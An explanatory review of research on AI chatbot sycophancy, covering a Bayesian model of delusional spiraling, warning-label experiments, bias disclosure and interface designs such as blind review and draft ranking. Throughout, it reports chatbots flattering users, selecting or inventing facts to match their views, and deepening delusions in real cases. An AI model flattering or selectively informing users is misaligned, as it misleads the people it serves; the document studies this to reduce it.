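Repeating Study 5 with something at stake would also help. Participants could choose between a sycophantic and a challenging AI, once for a conversation about their week and once for help with a letter that earns them money if the recruiter likes it. People who want comfort but don't mistake it for information should often choose the sycophantic AI for the conversation and the challenging one for the letter. People who choose the sycophantic AI for both might believe its praise, or might find criticism so unpleasant that they would rather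 lose the money. The ticket prices could help distinguish these explanations.

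## What warning users about sycophancy does

Most people in these experiments had to notice an AI's flattery for themselves. Warning them in advance could spare them that, but they would still have to work out how much weight to give each reply.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a warning could help someone who reasons perfectly. They wanted to explain "delusional spiraling", in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people confident in outlandish beliefs. One of their examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

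### A model of a flattering conversation

In the model, a user starts out thinking that vaccines are as likely to be dangerous as safe. In fact they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view. A user who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70 percent of the time, and otherwise says they are safe.
2. The bot draws two facts about vaccines, such as the day's headlines. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward safety if vaccines are safe, and a 2/5 chance if they are dangerous.
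3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π, the reply is sycophantic, and the bot reports whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, even if that means inventing it. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule.

The bot isn't trying to convince the user of anything in particular. If the user changes sides, so do the sycophantic replies.

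A naive user assumes that every reply is honest, so they give each report of danger a likelihood ratio of 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5. One such report raises their belief in danger from 50 to 60 percent. They are then more likely to say in the next round that vaccines are dangerous, and a sycophantic reply will support that claim too. Once they have heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, their odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is more than 99 percent confidence.

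Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reaches 99 percent confidence in the falsehood at any point within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Spirals are rare with an honest bot (π = 0). Its reports point toward the truth 60 percent of the time, and a spiral requires the misleading reports to outnumber the others by 12. Even in an endless conversation, the chance of that ever happening is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)¹², or about 0.8 percent. The rate of spirals rises with π and is significantly higher even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, the naive user becomes convinced of the falsehood half the time, because the replies no longer depend on the facts and the outcome depends on which views the user happens to voice early.

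A bot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user said, also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero. Agreement therefore adds to the harm of false information, because each agreeing reply strengthens the belief that prompted it.

### A user who expects flattery

Chandra and colleagues then modeled an informed user, representing someone who has heard and understood a warning. This user knows how both kinds of reply work but not how common the sycophantic kind is, and initially treats every value of π as equally likely. After each reply, the user updates their estimates of π and of whether vaccines are safe.

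Suppose the informed user says that vaccines are dangerous and the bot reports a fact that supports this. The average value of π is one half at this point, so the chance of hearing support is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 percent if vaccines are dangerous and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70 percent if they are safe. The ratio is only 8 ÷ 7, or about 1.14, so the user's belief that vaccines are dangerous rises to 53 percent instead of 60. If the bot contradicts the user, the ratio stays at the full 1.5, because a sycophantic reply would have agreed and so the reply must be honest.

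The same reply also changes the user's estimate of π, the probability that a reply is sycophantic. One agreement raises the estimate from 50 to about 56 percent, and one contradiction lowers it to 33 percent. If the user knew that π was 0.9, another agreement would have a likelihood ratio of just 1.02, making it very weak evidence about vaccine safety. This is discounting in the strict sense, and the user does it without being told whether vaccines are safe.

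In the simulations, informed users learned, on average, how sycophantic their bot was. With a very sycophantic bot, their confidence stayed near 50 percent because they had no reliable source. With a mostly honest one, they moved toward the truth. They had catastrophic spirals much less often than naive users, but still significantly more often than the honest-bot baseline at sycophancy rates (π) from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate of spirals declined from π = 0.6 upward, because users quickly detect a bot that almost always agrees.

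Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect because the honest replies sometimes contradict the user, which makes the bot look trustworthy. After one contradiction, the ratio for the next agreement rises from 1.14 to 1.22.

### Flattering with true facts

Chandra and colleagues tested whether preventing a chatbot from making things up would solve the problem. Their sycophantic bot could report only true facts, but it could choose which of two to mention. Naive users spiraled less often with this bot than with the one that invented facts, but the rate still rose with π.

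The arithmetic shows how true facts can mislead. Suppose every reply is sycophantic. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot can support this whenever at least one of its two facts points that way, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of the time. If the user says they are safe, the bot reports a fact suggesting danger only when both facts do, or 0.4² = 16 percent of the time. For a user whose belief in danger is q, the chance that the next report suggests danger is therefore:

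0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

When q is above about 71 percent, this exceeds one half, so a naive user is more likely to hear a misleading fact than a helpful one, even though every fact is true.

Among informed users, selected facts caused more spirals than invented ones. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selection is harder to detect. When a user wrongly says that vaccines are dangerous, an honest bot supports the claim 40 percent of the time, a bot that always selects facts 64 percent, and a bot that always invents them 100 percent. Selected facts also carry some real information. Agreement from a bot that always selects facts is about 1.3 times as likely when the user is right as when the user is wrong (0.84 ÷ 0.64), so even a user who knows what the bot is doing should give it some weight. For a bot that always invents facts, the ratio is 1. Users can therefore become confident from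 selected facts, and occasionally they are wrong.

People also seem to respond to selected facts. PsyPost reports that in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, the one-sided presentation of facts, rather than the validation, made people's views more extreme and more certain. A warning about false praise wouldn't help an applicant recognize flattery that relies on selected facts.

### A limit on the informed user's errors

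The informed user has a correct picture of the bot, so their confidence matches their accuracy. When they first become 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, they are wrong at most 1 time in 100.

If 9,900 conversations take place in a world where vaccines are dangerous and 9,900 in a world where they are safe, the user can be rightly sure of danger in at most 9,900 conversations, and so wrongly sure of it in at most 100. That is 1 in 99 of the conversations in the world where vaccines are safe, or about 1.01 percent. This limit holds however long the conversations last.

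This limit is a case of Ville's inequality. If vaccines are safe, the informed user's odds that they are dangerous behave like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games without borrowing. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $99 is at most 1 in 99.

The limit applies to the average over the user's initial beliefs about π, so the rate can exceed 1.01 percent at some values of π if it is lower at others. The simulations fit this. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the vertical axis goes up to 1.5 percent for informed users and 60 percent for naive users.

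Chandra and colleagues conclude that even an ideal reasoner is "vulnerable" to delusional spiraling. This is true in the sense that a warning doesn't remove all the risk that sycophancy adds. They compare the result to *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory in economics about influencing people who know how they are being influenced. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 80 percent likely to be guilty. A perfect investigation leads to 20 convictions. If the prosecutor chooses a method that also incriminates five innocent people, the judge will convict all 25, even knowing the method, because 20 of the 25 are guilty. But the prosecutor can't get a 26th conviction, just as the bot can't push the informed user's average error rate above 1 in 99.

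Calling warned users "vulnerable" is misleading, though, if it suggests that they face a large risk. Even a naive user talking to a perfectly honest bot can have an error rate of up to 0.8 percent, since anyone willing to be 99 percent sure of things should expect to be wrong about some of them. With 10,000 conversations per setting, an increase of only about 0.3 percentage points above the baseline is enough to be statistically significant. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases matter when a product has many users, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people. That is a good reason for developers to reduce sycophancy, but it doesn't mean that a warning fails the typical user.

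Chandra and colleagues also treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist sycophancy, so if the ideal reasoner fails, we shouldn't be surprised when people do. The argument works well for naive users, who fail half the time at π = 1 despite flawless reasoning. It is much weaker for warned users, because the ideal reasoner almost always resists after a warning. If real people keep spiraling after a warning, the main cause is probably something the model leaves out.

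### How real users differ from the model

How well users can discount flattery depends partly on how likely they think it is to begin with. If a user initially gives probability w to the bot's true value of π, their error rate with that bot is at most 1 ÷ (99w). This limit is about 10 percent for someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the bot always flatters, but about 50 percent, no better than the naive user's rate, for someone who thinks the chance is 2 percent. Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in AI starts high, so many users may be closer to the naive user. A convincing warning could protect them by raising w.

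The informed user also knows how common each kind of fact would be if vaccines were safe and if they were dangerous. But an applicant rarely knows how many good points a typical bad letter has, so they can't tell how selective an assistant's praise is.

Real users don't always become skeptical when flattery is heavy. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm from them. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy. Under the model, users should easily detect sycophancy at such a high rate, yet all 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking. Because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed, their data can't show how many other users become skeptical of heavy flattery.

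Suspecting a chatbot of sycophancy doesn't always protect users either. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both continued to spiral after they came to suspect it. According to PPC Land, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed Brooks's conversations and found agreement in 86 percent of exchanges and flattery in 91 percent. Unlike the modeled user, who cares only about the truth, a real user may also want the flattering belief to be true.

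The model may also exaggerate the danger of ordinary advice, because real assistants often tell users things they didn't know. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment in which the standard assistant was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it still made people's choices more alike on average, and more accurate when there was a correct answer. With a more sycophantic version, people's choices converged less but did not, on average, diverge, whereas the simulated bot does make people diverge.

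### Testing warning labels

A warning label gives a user much less information than the informed user has. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people recruited online. Each participant had been in a dispute similar to one of four scenarios, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

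The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The AI label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label identified the chatbot as AI and added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label repeated the sycophancy label and added that this had been shown to have "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

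Afterward, participants rated the chatbot and said whether their behavior in the dispute had been right or wrong. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each label changed the average answer compared with no label.

| Measure | AI label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
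|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the AI | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of answers | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
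| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The two labels that mentioned sycophancy made people trust the AI less, see it as less objective, and feel less inclined to return to it. The last change suggests that such labels could reduce dependence on the AI, though the researchers measured only what people expected to do. All these changes were small. With an effect of 0.15, a randomly chosen person who saw the label would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 54 percent of the time.

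No label detectably changed how right people thought they had been or how much they intended to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a sycophantic AI without reducing its influence, so the labels might give a false sense of protection.

The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated drops in people's belief that they were right, 0.08 and 0.09, are nearly as large as the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. Only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the labels affected it more. The data don't rule out drops in people's belief that they were right of up to 0.19 from the sycophancy label and 0.20 from the impact label, both larger than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting.

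The results are clearer for people's intentions to repair the conflict. The impact label is unlikely to have raised these by more than 0.09, which is below the researchers' threshold, while the sycophancy label could have raised them by as much as 0.17. A large benefit from any of these labels is therefore unlikely, but they could still slightly reduce the AI's influence.

It is also unclear how much the AI's sycophancy influenced people, and so how much influence the labels could have removed, because all four groups talked to the same sycophantic AI and none talked to a neutral one. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't settle this, because they compared an approving AI with a disapproving one.

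### Why a warning might not change people's minds

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label affects people's considered opinion of the AI, while flattery works by making them feel understood. People felt just as understood with the labels as without them. Similarly, the shoppers in Chan and Sengupta's study recognized a store's flattery as insincere and still responded to it. But this explanation makes it a little puzzling that the labels made people less interested in returning, since feeling understood was closely linked to seeking the AI's advice in the three-week study of sycophantic AI.

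Another of their explanations is that people may accept that an AI flatters others without thinking it flatters them. The label says that the AI "may" agree with people who are wrong, which leaves users free to assume they are right. People can also believe they understand a system better after reading a label about it, and then rely on the system more.

A warning may also fail because it gives users no better information. An applicant who fully discounts an assistant's praise of a letter goes back to their original opinion of it, and the warning can't correct that opinion if it was too high. Likewise, a participant who already felt justified in a quarrel could ignore all of the AI's approval and still feel justified. The researchers didn't compare people's views before and after the conversation, so we can't tell how many were in this position.

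The AI also gave reasons over eight turns, and a biased speaker's reasons can still be right. A user might distrust the AI's verdict but accept one of its arguments, such as that the other person had broken a promise first. To discount that argument properly, the user would have to think about what the AI had left out.

Labels do work for some kinds of false information. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Martel and Rand (2024), who found that fact-checkers' warnings made people less likely to believe false content and less willing to share it. Those warnings mark a particular claim as doubtful, whereas the sycophancy label was the same whether the AI's last reply was fair or flattering. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced in political discussions.

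Warnings that appear at the relevant moment may work better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested defenses against "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics, in conversations with an AI. Some participants learned about the tactics beforehand ("prebunking"), and others got warnings during the conversation. Each approach came with or without "cognitive forcing", a step that makes users stop and think. Warnings during the conversation, without the extra step, led people to comply with the AI less often. But these people didn't report the manipulation more often, and they rated their own awareness at 3.12 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.51 in the group with no defense. That difference could be due to chance.

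This is nearly the reverse of what Ibrahim and colleagues found, since behavior here changed without a detectable change in perception. Many dark patterns have nothing to do with sycophancy, so the result may not apply to praise. But it shows that asking people whether they noticed manipulation is a poor way to judge whether a warning worked.

### When human advisors disclose a bias

Researchers found problems with warnings about biased advice long before chatbots. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an advisor, and earned more if their estimates were accurate. Some advisors earned more when the estimates were high, and some of the people they advised were told this.

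People who knew about the conflict generally discounted the advice too little. Disclosure also made the advisors exaggerate more. Cain and colleagues say this was because advisors felt the warning made exaggeration morally acceptable, and because they wanted to make up for the discounting they expected. Disclosure can therefore leave people worse off. For example, if an advisor overstates the value by $4 without disclosure and by $8 with it, a listener who accepts the first figure is off by $4, while one who subtracts $2 from the second is off by $6.

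In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write that disclosure would probably work if advisors and the people they advise were perfectly rational and informed. This fits the 1 in 99 limit for the ideal user. Real people also face social pressure. Disclosure can lower their trust in an advisor while making them feel more obliged to comply, since refusing could look like an accusation. People probably feel less of this pressure with a chatbot, so social pressure is unlikely to explain why the warning labels had so little influence.

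A language model has no conscience, so a label can't make it feel less guilty about flattering users. In the label experiment, the model also had the same instructions for every group, so the experiment couldn't show any change in the advisor's behavior. But developers decide how sycophantic an assistant is, and they might feel less need to fix the problem after warning users about it. No study has tested this.

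A disclosure may be more useful if people also see unbiased advice. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw the two together, because the contrast gives them an idea of how large the bias is. An applicant who reads that an assistant "may" flatter can't tell from the label whether to take 5 points or 30 off the grade it gave their letter. An honest critique of the same letter would give them a better idea.

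### Labels in law

Laws so far mostly require the simplest kind of label, a disclosure that the chatbot is AI. California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to make this disclosure if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. According to PPC Land, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required interactive AI systems to identify themselves as artificial since August 2, 2026, but doesn't address how they select what to tell users.

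Ibrahim and colleagues also cite New York's Senate Bill S9051B, from the 2025–2026 legislative session, which would ban AI companies from offering minors features considered unsafe. Moore and colleagues report that 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

In the experiment, the label most like the notices these disclosure laws require had no detectable effect. The laws can still be useful, because their main purpose is to keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a human. But an applicant who already knows that an assistant is AI learns nothing from such a notice about whether its praise is deserved.

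## Interface designs that could make AI praise informative

An applicant who reads a warning label learns that an assistant may flatter, but not whether a particular "excellent" is informative. Other designs could supply evidence of whether it is, or get a more informative assessment from the same model. Researchers have tested few of these designs on people using a sycophantic AI.

| Design | What the applicant would learn | Evidence so far |
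|---|---|---|
| Record of past praise | How often good and bad letters get praise | Tests of other decision aids |
| Test submissions | Whether the assistant praises a letter known to be bad | Users' anecdotes; no known experiment |
| Critical assessment beside the usual one | Which faults the praise left out | Critical prompts tested with sycophantic AI; no known test of the paired display |
| User's judgment first | What the applicant thought before hearing praise | Tests of other decision aids |
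| Hidden authorship | What the model concludes when it doesn't know whose letter it is | Tests of sycophantic models, without users |
| Ranking | Which drafts are better than others | Tests of models as judges, without users |

### A record of past praise

The simplest display would put a count beside each compliment, such as "This assistant praised 94 of the last 100 cover letters." But frequency alone is a weak clue to whether a letter is good. A more useful display would show how often the assistant praises good letters and how often it praises bad ones. If the rates were 98 and 90 percent, the applicant could see that they barely differ. Someone other than the assistant would first have to judge the letters, so a developer could pay recruiters to grade a few hundred samples.

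Checking praise against real outcomes would take far more data. Suppose again that good letters lead to an interview 10 percent of the time and bad ones 5 percent, and that half of all letters are good. If an assistant praises 80 percent of the good letters and 20 percent of the bad ones, the letters it praises lead to an interview 9 percent of the time and the rest 6 percent. Detecting that gap reliably takes about 1,200 praised letters and 1,200 unpraised ones, more than any applicant writes. A company could pool its users' results, but many users would never report back, and an assistant that praises everything would leave no unpraised letters to compare.

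Accuracy figures affect how much people trust a model. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people saw the accuracy percentages of two machine-learning models and trusted the more accurate one more. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both substantially influenced trust, while the confidence score attached to each prediction had little influence. Showing users how accurate an assistant's past praise has been might therefore influence their trust more than having the assistant state how sure it is about each compliment.

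None of these models flattered anyone, though, and people can trust the better model more while still trusting either one too much or too little. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that many studies measure trust with one overall rating, which can't show whether that trust is calibrated. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that estimates calibration while people work, classed people without financial expertise as over-trusting in 20 of 27 steps of a financial task, and hiring experts as over-trusting in 15 of 34 steps of a hiring task. These figures depend on thresholds the researchers chose.

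A record can also describe a different assistant from the one the user sees. Researchers usually test models through an API, the connection that programmers use, but *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that four major models were mostly more sycophantic in their consumer apps. The apps softened criticism more, for example, although they were less sycophantic in some other ways. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that a user's earlier conversations can also raise sycophancy. An accurate record would have to come from the app itself, with a typical user's history loaded, and start again after every update.

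### Submitting bad work on purpose

A "test this assistant" button could make a damaged copy of the applicant's letter, submit it in a new conversation and show the assistant's verdict. Suppose the applicant thinks the assistant is equally likely to be a critic that praises 20 percent of bad letters or a flatterer that praises 90 percent. If it praises one damaged copy, the chance that it is a flatterer rises from 50 to 82 percent. Praise for a second copy, with different damage, raises it to 95 percent.

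Some ChatGPT users in Noshin and colleagues' study already ran tests like this by hand, and some posed as a different person to see whether the answer changed. Their posts show that ordinary users can think of this method, but they don't show that it helps users judge later praise better.

An assistant may catch the wrong employer's name and still praise a letter full of vague claims, so a passed test could give the applicant false confidence. The inserted faults should resemble the ones the applicant worries about, but a beginner may not know which faults to worry about. Developers could also train a model to spot the faults that the button inserts, though it is harder to prepare a model for faults that applicants insert themselves.

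### A critical assessment beside the usual one

The screen could show the assistant's usual reply on the left and a separate critique on the right. The critique would come from a new conversation with instructions to find the letter's most serious weakness and quote the sentence that contains it, so the applicant could check it.

Suppose the critic reports a serious fault in 80 percent of bad letters and 20 percent of good ones. If the applicant initially sees a 50 percent chance that the letter is good, and the flatterer's praise adds almost nothing, a report of a serious fault lowers that estimate to about 20 percent, and a report of no serious fault raises it to about 80 percent. But if the critic's instructions make it report a serious fault in every letter, the applicant learns no more from its reports than from the praise.

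The main weakness of critical prompting, the practice of telling a model to be critical or not to flatter, is that it may make feedback less positive without making it more accurate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) scored how positive a small Llama model's critiques of math solutions, arguments and poems were. One anti-sycophancy prompt lowered the average score from 49.4 to 25.3. A more assertive prompt lowered it to 34.9 but left the score for poems unchanged, though it worked better in another model. These scores don't show whether the critiques became more accurate.

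Other tests were less encouraging. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" had little effect on most sycophancy and increased it in some models. In *Beacon* (2025), prompts generally failed to reduce sycophancy and often made the model worse at choosing the better of two replies.

A prompt can also overcorrect. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave models both sides of 60 disputes and varied only which side belonged to the user. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the user on average, but it favored the other party when told not to be sycophantic.

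The closest test with users is Naveed and Fain's writing study, in which an accuracy-first assistant didn't detectably improve people's emails. The researchers also told all four versions of the assistant to help participants improve their own writing, which may have made the versions more alike. Each participant saw feedback from only one version, so the study didn't test whether seeing two contrasting assessments helps.

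The critique could come from another company's model. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the least sycophantic replies to people describing conflicts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's were among the most sycophantic. Two models may still miss the same fault if they were trained on similar text.

Applicants could also read only the kinder column. *Writer-Defined AI Personas for On-Demand Feedback Generation* (2023) describes a study of 16 writers who got feedback from several AI personas. One writer who was about to finish went back for the opinion of a persona called "best friend". All 16 called the feedback helpful, but that is weak evidence that it was right.

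### Asking for the user's judgment first

An interface could hold back the assistant's verdict until the applicant has graded the letter. The applicant would then have an opinion that the praise hadn't influenced, though the praise itself would be no more informative. Like other forms of cognitive forcing, this delay makes people stop and think first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of initially withholding an AI's suggestion, with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace, and with what. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

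When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48 percent of the time with cognitive forcing. They picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time without forcing and 27 percent with it, compared with 49 percent for people who had no AI. Forcing therefore undid a little less than half of the harm to accuracy on these questions. It didn't improve performance across all questions. The three forms of forcing didn't differ detectably, so the study doesn't show that answering before seeing the suggestion works better than waiting for it.

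Answering first may help less with praise. The simulated AI's mistakes could contradict what people saw on the plate, whereas flattery usually confirms what the user already hopes. An applicant who rates their own weak letter 8 out of 10 and then reads "excellent" sees no conflict, though one who rated it 5 might. In the dots experiments, participants who got no feedback still trusted advisors who agreed with them, even though they had answered first.

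The interface must also hide the grade from the assistant. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people recorded their leaning before they consulted an AI, and the AI's advice disproportionately favored that leaning. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a test of seven model families in which the models agreed with a wrong belief an average of 63.7 percent of the time when it was presented in a statement such as "I believe the answer is X."

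Later evidence on writing is mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for workplace writing, some of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, about what would happen if a step changed, about both, or about neither. Those who considered only assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was reliable only when compared with those who considered only changed steps, not with those who got no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions at all. The study therefore gives no clear reason to add such questions.

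### Hiding who wrote the work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked AI assistants for feedback on math solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants often gave the same text more positive feedback when told that the user wrote it or really liked it. A "blind review" button could remove those cues by sending only the text to a new conversation, with no name, chat history or memory of the user.

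Newer models also judge the user more leniently than they would a stranger. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, presenting each post once as a stranger's account and once as the user's own message. Of the posts where it had judged the stranger to be in the wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld that judgment from the user in 27.7 percent, and a Llama model did so in 46.3 percent. Shifts in the other direction were rare. The models could evidently reach a critical verdict on these posts, so an interface would need to get that verdict to the user.

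The comparison exaggerates the effect of authorship somewhat, because the researchers asked for a judgment of the stranger's actions but sent the user's message without a question. An applicant who asks "Is this good?" is requesting a judgment. The study also supports leaving out the chat history. Gemini 2.5 Flash became 17 to 25 percentage points more sycophantic about these conflicts when it was given information about the user's emotional state, so an applicant who has just mentioned ten rejections may get softer feedback.

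Christian and Mazor tested a stricter form of blinding. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, got a verdict from a copy of the model whose input didn't show which party was the user, and gave that verdict to the original model. This reduced sycophancy much more than any instruction did. But GPT-4.1's final answer matched the blind verdict only 79 percent of the time, and more often when the verdict favored the user. An interface should therefore show the applicant the blind verdict directly instead of relying on the assistant to relay it.

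Blinding has its own problems. A cover letter contains many clues about its author, and a model may assume that whoever pastes in a letter wrote it. Telling the model that a stranger wrote it could make the feedback too harsh, since Sharma and colleagues used "I did not write" as a cue that the user disliked a text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels crediting a text to the judging model or to another source shifted the text's scores, and that it is still unclear whether hiding such labels reliably removes the bias.

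### Ranking drafts instead of praising them

Ranking an applicant's five draft letters would force even a flattering assistant to put one last. Five letters can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so a full ranking can carry up to log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An assistant that praises 98 percent of good letters and 90 percent of bad ones conveys only about 0.02 bits per letter if half the letters are good, or about 0.1 bits for all five.

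A ranking of the five drafts carries 6.9 bits only if every order was equally likely beforehand and the ranking is always right. A random ranking carries no information. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the best draft is good enough to send. The interface could fix this by ranking the drafts alongside one or two letters that recruiters have already graded. If all five drafts rank below a letter that recruiters found barely acceptable, the applicant needs to start again.

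Models tend to rank large differences well and small ones badly. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models compare student essays two at a time and combined the results with the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(quality of A − quality of B))

On this scale, a draft 3 points better than another wins 95 percent of the time, and one 0.2 points better wins only 55 percent. The models' rankings of 200 essays correlated with human grades at 0.67 to 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers swapped the order of the two essays, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict for 84 percent of the pairs furthest apart in quality and 62 percent of the closest pairs. An applicant's five drafts of the same letter are probably close in quality, which would make them the hardest kind to compare.

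Some larger models also favor an answer because of its position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models, the newest from spring 2026, on pairs of AI-written answers that experts had compared. Where the experts had a favorite, the models agreed with them 79 to 85 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the two positions almost equally often, while GPT-5.4 chose one of them about 58 percent of the time and the small Qwen 3 8B about 69 percent. Qwen's verdicts hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test, so asking the same question again wouldn't expose the bias, but swapping the order of the answers would.

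Five drafts make ten pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 20 comparisons. The software could run these in the background and report a tie whenever swapping the drafts changes the winner. Asking for the whole ranking at once takes less computation, but the order of the drafts can still affect the result. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026), models that ranked lists of recommendations gave different rankings when the same items appeared in a different order. Pairwise comparisons can also form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes such inconsistency as frequent, but Brocai and Becker found few complete circles. Most of the inconsistencies they saw involved ties.

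An AI can rank work consistently but by the wrong criterion. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o-mini rated research papers from their titles and abstracts. It rated the papers that later became the most cited above other papers only about 42 percent of the time, less often than chance. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model and had little to read, but an assistant could similarly rank cover letters by polish when recruiters care about experience.

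### What the designs cost

The software can handle ranking and blinding, but only the applicant can grade the letter or read a critique. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the interface as more complex with cognitive forcing (2.95 out of 5) than without it (2.64). When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was clearer among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who followed wrong advice about which ingredient to remove 57 percent of the time with forcing, down from 77 percent. Among the others, the rate fell from 50 to 37 percent, which could be due to chance. These designs may therefore do least for the people who are least inclined to question praise.

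Buçinca and colleagues suggest showing such steps only when they are likely to change the decision. For a cover letter, that could mean showing them once, just before the applicant sends it.

Developers have little commercial reason to build any of this. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes a "perverse incentive", in which users seek out the systems that distort their reasoning. A company that displays its assistant's praise rates shows customers how uninformative its compliments are, and may lose those who liked them. Outsiders could publish the rates instead. The researchers who compared apps with APIs built a tool for this, SycoUI, but bot defenses or an app redesign can interrupt its data collection.

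### Changing the model instead

A less sycophantic model would help every user without requiring them to run tests, grade their own work or read two columns. Ordinary levels of sycophancy also seem to be enough to do harm, which strengthens the argument for this change. Cheng and colleagues found that an approving AI made people less willing to make up after a quarrel, and their AI endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

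Developers can also reduce flattery. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and selected the best using the reward model from Anthropic's training of Claude 2. The selected answers were less sycophantic when the researchers added a request for truthful answers before the text that the reward model scored. Current models also differ widely in how much they flatter, which suggests that a high level of flattery is avoidable.

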